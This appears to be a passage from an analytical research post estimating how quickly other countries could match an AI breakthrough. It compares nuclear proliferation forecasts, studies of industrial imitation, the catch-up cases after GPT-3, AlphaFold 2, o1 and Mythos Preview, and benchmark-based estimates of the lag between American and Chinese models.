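In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. At the end of 1979 there were eight at most, counting Israel and South Africa, neither of which had said it had nuclear weapons. Kennedy's warning was partly an argument for a ban on nuclear tests, as the Council for a Livable World notes. He thought a ban would keep other countries from getting the bomb. A warning like this can turn out wrong because it leads people to prevent what it predicts.

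Other forecasts named countries, which makes them easier to score. The table draws mainly on *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a review of six decades of such forecasts. The June 1963 list comes from *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a secret American intelligence estimate. Some of the lists forecast which countries could build nuclear weapons, and others forecast which countries would.

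| Forecast | Named, and later built a bomb | Named, no known bomb since | Later builders not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 (leading candidates) | France | Canada, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
| National Planning Association, 1960 (first group) | China, France, India | Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany | Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
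| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, February 1963 | China, India, Israel, South Africa | Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | North Korea, Pakistan |
| US intelligence, June 1963 | China, India, Israel | Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | Pakistan, South Africa | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, South Korea, Spain, Taiwan | North Korea |

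These lists have 43 entries, many of them repeats, and 13 of the entries are countries that built a bomb. Yusuf observes that every country that eventually built one was on some list of suspects, but the lists were long. The National Planning Association, a private American research body, named 26 countries in three groups and still left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

The ranking could be badly wrong too. In 1957 American analysts placed China and Israel behind a dozen other countries and thought both would need major foreign help to make even one bomb within ten years. China and Israel were two of the next three countries to build one. China got Soviet help at first but finished its bomb without it.

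Predictions of when countries would test their first bomb were no better. In 1948 American intelligence analysts thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and they repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. They were wrong by nearly four years about the rival they watched most closely. They did better with China in 1960, when they expected a test between 1962 and 1964, but two years later they made their forecast worse by predicting a delay.

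Most early forecasters assumed that a country able to build a bomb would build one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. McNamara's memorandum also rated countries' motive, which predicted who would build a bomb much better than ability did. Of the four countries without a bomb that he rated moderate or higher, China and Israel built one, while Egypt and West Germany did not. Nearly all the countries he rated low or unclear did not build one. He also thought India's low interest might change if China got the bomb, and India tested one ten years after China did.

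Later analysts gave more weight to intent, and some of their forecasts were good. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, they named India as the only likely newcomer and expected no widespread proliferation over the next decade, according to the Wilson Center. They were right that few countries would get the bomb, but they missed Israel, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* shows.

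Even after this, experts kept predicting too many new nuclear states. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* reports that experts polled by Senator Richard Lugar's office in 2004 and 2005 expected as many as seven by 2016. The article counts none, presumably because it treats North Korea, which first tested in 2006, as already nuclear. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, suggests that the error kept recurring because American experts and officials shared one view of nuclear history, which shaped what they could imagine happening next.

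### How fast companies copy each other

Nuclear weapons are not typical of technology in general, because governments built them in secret and never sold them. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied more ordinary technology in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), for which he surveyed 100 American manufacturers. Rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They had detailed information about how the finished product or process worked within about a year.

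A firm that knows how a product works still needs time and money to make it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that imitators spent on average about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. In roughly one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked.

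These averages give a rough estimate of the lag. Suppose a breakthrough takes 18 months to develop, and a rival learns the details a year after it is finished. If imitation takes 70 per cent of the original time, the rival needs about 13 more months and finishes about two years behind. That is outside the one-year window but well within the five-year one. The figures are only a starting point, because they come from American firms of the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Those firms also hired from the same pool of engineers, so the lag is probably longer for a foreign rival.

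Andrea and Mauro Gilli think that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) compares Germany's effort to match the *Dreadnought*, a new British battleship, before the First World War with China's effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had comparable ships within a few years, largely because its civilian industry already had most of the skills. China struggled for far longer, despite a huge industrial base and extensive cyber-espionage. The Gillis attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter depends on millions of lines of software and on parts that fail because of small errors, and organisations that have built such aircraft before hold much of the knowledge.

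China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 11 years after the F-22. That delay could support the Gillis' argument that advanced weapons are hard to copy, or it could show that determined imitators eventually succeed. Under either reading, it is longer than both time windows.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear record is most useful as a guide if the breakthrough depends on scale, because chips would then play the role that fissile material plays in nuclear weapons. In both cases, a country trying to follow may understand the method perfectly and still lack the one input it can't improvise. By that comparison, one country would normally follow within five years, and a second would be a borderline case.

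The number for AI is probably somewhat higher, perhaps one to three. Companies buy huge quantities of advanced chips for commercial use, but nobody stockpiled bomb-grade uranium for that purpose. The number of chips needed to repeat an advance also falls every year, while the amount of material needed for a bomb did not fall in a comparable way. The Gillis' argument is strongest for making the chips and much weaker for using them.

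The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on theft. After stealing a blueprint, the Soviet Union still had years of construction to do, and stealing a bomb would have given it only one. Stolen AI model weights are the finished product, with the tacit skill built in, and the thief can copy them freely. One reader in Katja Grace's 2014 reading group argued that the same applies to joint projects, since a partner that leaves a nuclear programme needs its own reactors, while one that leaves an AI programme may need only some thumb drives.

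The history of states choosing not to build nuclear weapons is harder to apply to superintelligence. Hymans thinks states gave up the bomb because it is useless for almost every military purpose. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits treaties, penalties and American promises to defend allies. Hymans's reason would largely not apply to superintelligence, which would be useful for nearly everything and which companies would want whether or not their governments did. But American promises might have an equivalent. West Germany and Japan could do without a bomb because the United States protected them with its own, and an ally that could rent a superintelligence on reliable terms might similarly decide not to build one. Its decision would depend heavily on how far it trusted those terms, as it did with nuclear guarantees.

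The American monopoly is also the one case in which a leader had years to stop its followers. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which it would have given up its bombs to an international agency, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of violators. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could expect to lose every vote, and he had a bomb three years later.

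The history of nuclear weapons has no precedent for the automation of AI research, because owning a bomb did not make American physicists faster at designing the next one.

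## How quickly earlier AI advances were matched abroad

AI has its own short record to compare with the bomb's. Several times since 2020, one laboratory has done something that no other could, and laboratories in other countries have then tried to match it. How quickly they did so depended partly on whether they had the finished model, the method, or only the news that it worked. Leaders released different combinations of the three, so comparing the cases gives a rough idea of how much each helps a follower.

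### The countries that followed GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. The paper explained the design and the training, but not the software that spread the work over many chips. OpenAI kept the weights private and let outsiders use the model only over the internet. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities (2022), is the most detailed account of what happened next.

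DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. Meta published the first deliberate copy, OPT-175B, after 23 months. Cottier accepted it as a replication because its average score over 14 tests was only about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3's, but added in January 2023 that it was very probably a good deal weaker overall. By that judgement, nobody who set out to copy GPT-3 had succeeded in two years, although several teams building their own large models had matched it.

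Meta is American, so its copy does not add a country to the count. The table shows the first comparable model from each country outside the United States. Most of the dates are estimates of when training finished, and Cottier describes the database behind the study as incomplete.

| Country | Model and developer | Months after GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Gopher, DeepMind | 7 | Better |
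| South Korea | HyperClova, Naver | 12 | Perhaps as good |
| Israel | Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 Labs | About 12 | Similar |
| China | Yuan 1.0, Inspur | About 14 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| France, with international partners | BLOOM, BigScience | 26 | Similar at first sight, later judged weaker |

Between zero and three other countries matched GPT-3 within a year, depending on how one counts. Gopher counts for Britain only if DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, is treated as British. Cottier gave even odds that South Korea's HyperClova was as powerful as GPT-3. Israel's Jurassic-1-Jumbo has an estimated date between April and August 2021, so it may have missed the one-year mark. By the summer of 2022 the total was up to five.

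South Korea and Israel are the surprising entries, because a ranking by total spending on AI would surely have put China ahead of both. South Korea's Naver is a large internet company that could easily afford the attempt, but Israel's AI21 Labs was a start-up that had raised about $34.5 million, so a training run costing a few million was a big risk. In China, Huawei and its partners had tried earlier, training a model called PanGu-alpha by about October 2020, but they used a sixth of GPT-3's compute and the model was clearly weaker. Sber, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state, reproduced GPT-3's design with only 13 billion weights and got a much worse model.

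Publication delays hid the order in which countries caught up. DeepMind published Gopher a year after training it, so a list of published models in the summer of 2021 would have included South Korea but not Britain. OpenAI had also delayed its own paper, by about four months on Cottier's estimate, so the real lags were probably a few months longer than those in the table.

### What held the followers back

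Compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, it estimates totals of about $49 million and $6 million. Most of the saving came from a newer generation of Nvidia chips, which did up to six times as much computation per dollar. In a typical project to match GPT-3, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

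Expertise was the second most important requirement, and money could partly replace it. With a total compute budget of $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022. With $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training large models could have done it. Free software from Nvidia also helped by supplying much of what OpenAI's paper had left out, and the teams behind OPT-175B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and BLOOM all used Nvidia's tools.

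Almost any government could have found $10 million, yet Cottier was 85 per cent confident that no university, very small company or purely state-run laboratory had publicly built such a model alone in those two years. Governments that took part mostly backed existing teams. French state agencies gave BLOOM computing time worth about $3.4 million, and a Chinese government-sponsored laboratory supplied computing for a Baidu model. Most countries lacked a company or research group that wanted to build such a model and knew how.

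Image generators spread much faster than language models like GPT-3, and small groups soon matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2. This was partly because image generators needed less compute. Stable Diffusion, one of the rival systems, took only about a sixth as much compute to train as GPT-3.

### Knowing that it works

Google and DeepMind had the chips, engineers and data to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Cottier thinks they didn't realize how useful a much larger language model would be, or how predictable the gains from size were. DeepMind was already moving towards larger language models when the GPT-3 paper came out, but Geoffrey Irving, who worked on its Gopher model, recalled that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had paid less attention to scaling and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 brought both companies'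 work forward by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months.

Overall, publicity sped up the followers more than anything else did. The GPT-3 paper generated less of this publicity than the examples that people with early access to the model later posted on Twitter.

Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon broke four minutes after Roger Bannister did. Much of the effect comes from how laboratories decide whether to fund an attempt. Suppose an attempt costs $10 million and success would be worth $50 million. A laboratory that gives itself a 10 per cent chance expects to lose $5 million and does not try. After a rival succeeds, the same laboratory might put its chances at 60 per cent and expect to gain $20 million, although it has learned nothing about the method. Knowing that success is possible also gives it a reason to keep going when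 its first attempts fail. The Livermore physicists who designed a bomb from library books likewise knew that a bomb could be built.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, comes closest to a clean test. DeepMind entered it in an international contest in late 2020 and won easily, but did not publish the details until July 2021. Until then, outsiders knew that the system went straight from sets of related protein sequences to a finished structure and that it used attention, the mechanism at the centre of the Transformer, but they did not know the specific architecture or the training tricks.

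Within seven months a small academic team, led from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, had built RoseTTAFold, a system that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2. On the contest's proteins it scored about 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. It trained for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly half of AlphaFold 2's compute. Many countries could have afforded that, so this case is the best available evidence of how quickly others could match a breakthrough that needs little compute. The team needed only an outline of AlphaFold 2's method and the news that it had worked to achieve most of its accuracy. It is unknown how long the team would have taken to close the remaining gap without more information, because DeepMind's full paper came out on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper.

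### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that results improved with longer reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek nearly matched o1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced it. American rivals may have been faster. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had a working version of the technique behind o1 within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the actual lags were probably longer in both cases.

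DeepSeek then published a paper on its method and released its model, R1, with open weights, which mattered more for the number of countries that could follow. It also used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8 for R1. LG in South Korea and Mistral in France released reasoning models in March and June 2025, but by then they no longer had to work out the method from OpenAI's hints. A leader's method therefore stays secret only until the first follower publishes it, and that follower may have good reasons to do so, such as winning customers or denying the leader its advantage.

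R1 is less useful as evidence about a breakthrough that depends on scale. Reasoning came from a new way to train models of a size that several companies could already build, so the followers already had most of the equipment they needed when they learned of the method.

### Mythos, a slower case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to prepare. It gave access to a few partners and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Rivals therefore knew about the model but had no published method and could not query it.

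Even so, the announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, predicted that such capabilities would spread before long. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts.

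Chinese developers took longer. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported in June that GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, could match American models at finding bugs, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which dated from February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it put GLM-5.2 level with a model from November 2025. Both comparison models came out before the jump in April. AISI may have slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 because it made no special effort to get the model's best performance.

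The next Chinese contender was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, about 100 days after the Mythos announcement. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be luck. But K3 averaged only 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models by then averaged 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 did not turn any of them into an attack that ran code of its choice, whereas the best American models did so for about 20.

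In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and compared it with Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. According to company figures reported in The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws (84.5 per cent against 83.8) but much worse at turning them into attacks (54.4 against 78.0). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would be around February. So after more than four months, a Chinese company had matched the advance in finding flaws but not in the harder task of turning them into attacks.

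The reason it took longer is unclear. Chinese companies could not train on Mythos Preview's answers, which may have denied them a shortcut, and they may also have been short of chips. A chip shortage alone seems less likely, though, because Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through further training on longer and more varied tasks. GLM-5.2 had scored 24 per cent on the attack-writing test when the two governments tested it, less than half of what Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. Different testers produced the two scores, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

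These results also do not show whether a third country came close. The official comparisons focused on American and Chinese models, so a capable Korean or French model would not have appeared in them.

By December, two newer OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). On broad tests the gap was smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a score only 93 days after a proprietary model had. A follower can apparently be close on average but still lag considerably on the ability that makes an advance important.

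### If the leader gives away less

| Advance | What rivals had to work with | First follower abroad | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, United States, 2020 | The news and most of the method | Britain | 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, Britain, 2020 | The news and an outline of the method | United States, with lower accuracy | 7 months |
| o1, United States, 2024 | The news, a few hints and paid access to the model | China, nearly level | 4 months |
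| Mythos Preview, United States, 2026 | The news | China, for finding flaws only | 4 months |

Advances described in more detail were not always matched sooner. DeepSeek had fewer details to work from than DeepMind had in 2020 but was faster, probably because it was better prepared. A laboratory that already has the chips and a strong team may need little more than the news that an advance has been made. With a published method and free tools, companies like AI21 Labs can follow too, and once a finished model is available, anyone with enough chips can run it. Each step adds countries, and the release of a finished model adds far more than the other two.

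In all four cases, rivals knew about the advance. A government or company close to superintelligence might announce nothing, and there is only a guess at how long rivals would then take. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the research on scaling behind it, another developer would have made an equivalent discovery in about six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to 18 months. Google and DeepMind were best placed to make that discovery, and the whole field published freely at the time. A country further from the frontier would surely have needed longer. GPT-3 also arrived about 11 months earlier than the trend in training compute suggested, which makes a quick independent discovery somewhat less likely.

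If hearing the news saves about six months, followers that needed four to seven months would have needed 10 to 13 without it, which is close to the one-year limit. Using Cottier's full interval, that time could be anywhere from five months to just over two years. Secrecy on this scale might reduce the number of countries that follow within one year from one to none, but make little difference to which countries follow within five years.

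That estimate is for a result achieved through scale or a new training method. It is a poor guide to how quickly others would match the automation of AI research, because the companies that DeepMind, DeepSeek and Z.ai were chasing still improved at roughly the speed of their human researchers and did not try to stop their rivals by force. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from using AI to speed up AI research as perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing".

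## The measured gap between American, Chinese and other models

Advances as large as o1 and Mythos Preview are rare, and between them developers improve their models in smaller steps. Researchers track this steadier progress by combining many tests into one index. They usually express a country's lag in months, by taking its best model's score and finding when the leading country first reached that score.

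### How to compute a lag

DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's capability index as of August 2026. The first American model at that level was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0. By this measure, V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind.

Epoch AI's own rule gives a smaller number. Epoch AI looks for the last day on which the best American model was no better than the best Chinese one, and treats scores within one point as equal. American companies barely improved on GPT-5 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.4 points, on 18 November. Counting from that day, V4 Pro was only five months behind. (Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out the same week, scored slightly higher, but the rule gives it the same starting date.)

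The longer figure is the time since American models first reached this level of ability, and the shorter one is the time since they surpassed it. The longer figure is more useful for counting the countries that would soon follow the leader, because a country that reaches superintelligence eight months after the leader is eight months late even if the leader made no progress in between.

Epoch AI applied this rule to every day from 2023 to the end of 2025 and found an average gap of seven months for China, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. GPT-4 had led the index for about a year, and no model since has led for a third as long.

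Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This measure is lenient because Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score. The best open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so the six-month lag is fairly close to the seven-month average for China.

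### How long each American record lasted

A lag computed this way looks backward from the follower. Scaling01 contrasts it with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Forecasting when followers will catch up requires the forward-looking gap, which is already known for older models. The table applies the one-point rule to scores from Epoch AI, except for Kimi K3's score, which scaling01 estimated from early results.

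| American model | First Chinese model at that level | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 |
| o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek R1 (updated), May 2025 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 (updated), July 2025 | 4 |
| o3, April 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | 7 to 8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, around 1 April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6 |
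| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |

Since GPT-4, Chinese developers have matched each of these records within four to eight months. They may take longer to match Mythos Preview. Scaling01 estimates its score at 161 and projects that Chinese models will reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90 per cent range of about nine to 14 months. The projection extends a trend line, and extending Moonshot's and Z.ai's trends separately gives a lag of a little under nine months.

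The longest lags therefore seem to follow the largest jumps. A key breakthrough would presumably be a very large jump, so the 14-month lag after GPT-4 may be a better guide than the seven-month average. China would be included in the one-year count if the lag were seven months, but not if it were 14.

### Why the measures disagree

CAISI (2026) also put V4 Pro about eight months behind. It gave the model nine tests in five subjects and fitted a standard model from educational testing. The probability that an AI model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

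*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)).

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March, which suggested a lag of only two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. On CAISI's three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so these tests barely distinguished the two models. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because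 CAISI committed to a list of tests before seeing the results.

A private test can also indicate how much a developer has tuned its model to public tests. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2, released in June, between two Anthropic models from April and May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Anthropic's May model scored 61.

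Tuning probably isn't the whole explanation, since a private test may be harder. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), some AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because they liked its speed and simplicity. They would probably have gone back to other models if it had been good only at benchmarks.

Kimi K3 produced the widest range of estimates. After its release on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said it had reset the race overnight. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Scaling01 put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. Short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent made up 58 per cent of the Artificial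 Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was strong at both.

Much of the excitement came from a ranking in which people compare web pages built by different models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 came first with 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the ranking uses the usual chess-style scale, voters would prefer Kimi K3's page to Claude Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time. But on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some American models solved close to 90. Most people can tell whether a web page looks good but not whether a proof is correct, so human preferences are a poor measure of the abilities that matter most for superintelligence.

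Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg's analysts put it at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, so a small percentage gap can correspond to a lag of several months.

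All these measures compare models that developers have announced or released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview, possibly not the final one, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Adding ChinaTalk's figure of two months for models that American laboratories keep in-house would raise the average Chinese lag from seven months to nine. Chinese developers sometimes hold back models too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk.

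### The figures for autumn 2026

The gap looked small in September, when Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured in hours of human work. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

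On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, the most popular one, giving 60 per cent of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. That is a gap of 21 per cent, compared with China Daily's figure of 3 per cent from the same month.

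Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Among models that anyone could download, GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model tied for the best score, 32, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). In August, GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on the older version of the index, 3 points behind Claude Opus 5. It fell to 26 points behind the leader partly because the tests became harder and partly because newer American models came out.

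The new index uses harder tests, which spread scores out more, so it does not prove that China suddenly fell behind in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one of them, a test of command-line work, but it scored 34 per cent on a set of scientific research tasks, against 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By late November, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, the overall gap had grown to 18 points.

| Measure | Model and date | Lag behind the American frontier |
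|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2 months |
| CAISI's tests | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI's tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Artificial Analysis' older index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.5 months |
| Epoch AI's index, early estimate | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |
| Length of tasks, from METR's data | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
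| Hacking ability, from Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

In December, 80,000 Hours put China six and a half months behind the United States across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens its rules on chips and American companies make their models harder to distil. Six to nine months seems the most reasonable estimate for late 2026, with the upper half of that range more likely if unreleased models are included.

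### Other countries on the same scale

Britain would be ahead of China if Google DeepMind counted as British. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the October index, 4 points more than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Epoch AI's data for early 2026 list DeepMind only under the United States, and Britain would not count separately under the strict definition of reaching a capability either.

Outside the United States and China, France has the clearest record. Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral released in April 2024, scored 121.2 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4, released thirteen months earlier, scored 126.0, so Mistral was more than a year behind. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9. OpenAI had passed that level with o1-mini in September 2024 and DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025, so France was about eight months behind the United States and nearly four behind China.

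This agrees with Negele and colleagues' estimate of 6 to 12 months for European companies. But the score is very uncertain. At the low end of its error range, Mistral Medium 3 was only about as good as GPT-4, which was then over two years old.

The United Arab Emirates briefly scored higher than China on the index. Its Falcon-40B, from May 2023, scored 103.5, well below GPT-4 but almost 14 points above Baichuan1-7B, the first Chinese model on the index, which came out a week later. Epoch AI thinks Baichuan1-7B was probably not the best China could do at the time. By September Alibaba's Qwen-14B had overtaken Falcon-40B with a score of 112.4. A small, rich country could thus appear to be ahead of China for a few months while the field was young and training was cheap.

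Axios also treats South Korea, Japan and Canada as homes of notable models, but the main comparisons focus on American and Chinese models and rarely allow a similar calculation for other countries. Rankings suggest that these countries were behind China in 2026. China's Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September, and the newer models ahead of it came from four American companies, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. If the third country is even four months behind China, as France was in 2025, it is around ten to 13 months behind the United States and may just miss the one-year window.

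These countries can run models much closer to the frontier than any they can build. Any of them can download an open-weight Chinese model, which puts them perhaps four to six months behind on Epoch AI's index, plus any delay before the developer releases the weights. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 chips, which is too much for many companies but easy for a government. A country that relied on such downloads would fall behind as soon as Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, and they would have a strong reason to withhold a superintelligence.

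### Whether the lag is stable, and what a stable lag means

China's lag fell sharply after GPT-4 and has since risen and fallen without a clear trend. It has narrowed on hacking tasks, where AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The autumn results, however, suggest a widening gap.

Projections disagree even more. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the older Artificial Analysis index but never cross on Epoch AI's index. Both projected crossovers are based on short periods in which Chinese companies did unusually well, so they are weak evidence that China will take the lead.

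Even if the lag stays at seven months, the gap in ability can grow if the leading models improve faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag now equals about 8 points, compared with about 4 at the earlier rate. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

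Task length shows the same effect. Scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks models can handle doubles about every four months, so a follower seven months behind can handle tasks about 30 per cent as long as the leader's. When the leader can handle tasks that take a person ten hours, the follower can handle three-hour tasks. At the same ratio, the follower reaches 300 hours when the leader reaches 1,000, or about half a year of work, so only the leader can handle a project that takes a person several months.

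These measurements come from years when the leaders sold access to most of their best models and followers could learn from them, partly by distillation. They are therefore most useful for predicting how soon others would match a breakthrough that comes from scaling up and that the leader sells access to. They do little to help predict the spread of one that needs little compute, because a country with no high-scoring model could use it as soon as it learned the method. If the leader automated AI research, the lag in months could stay the same while the gap in ability grew much larger.

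## Which countries have the computing power

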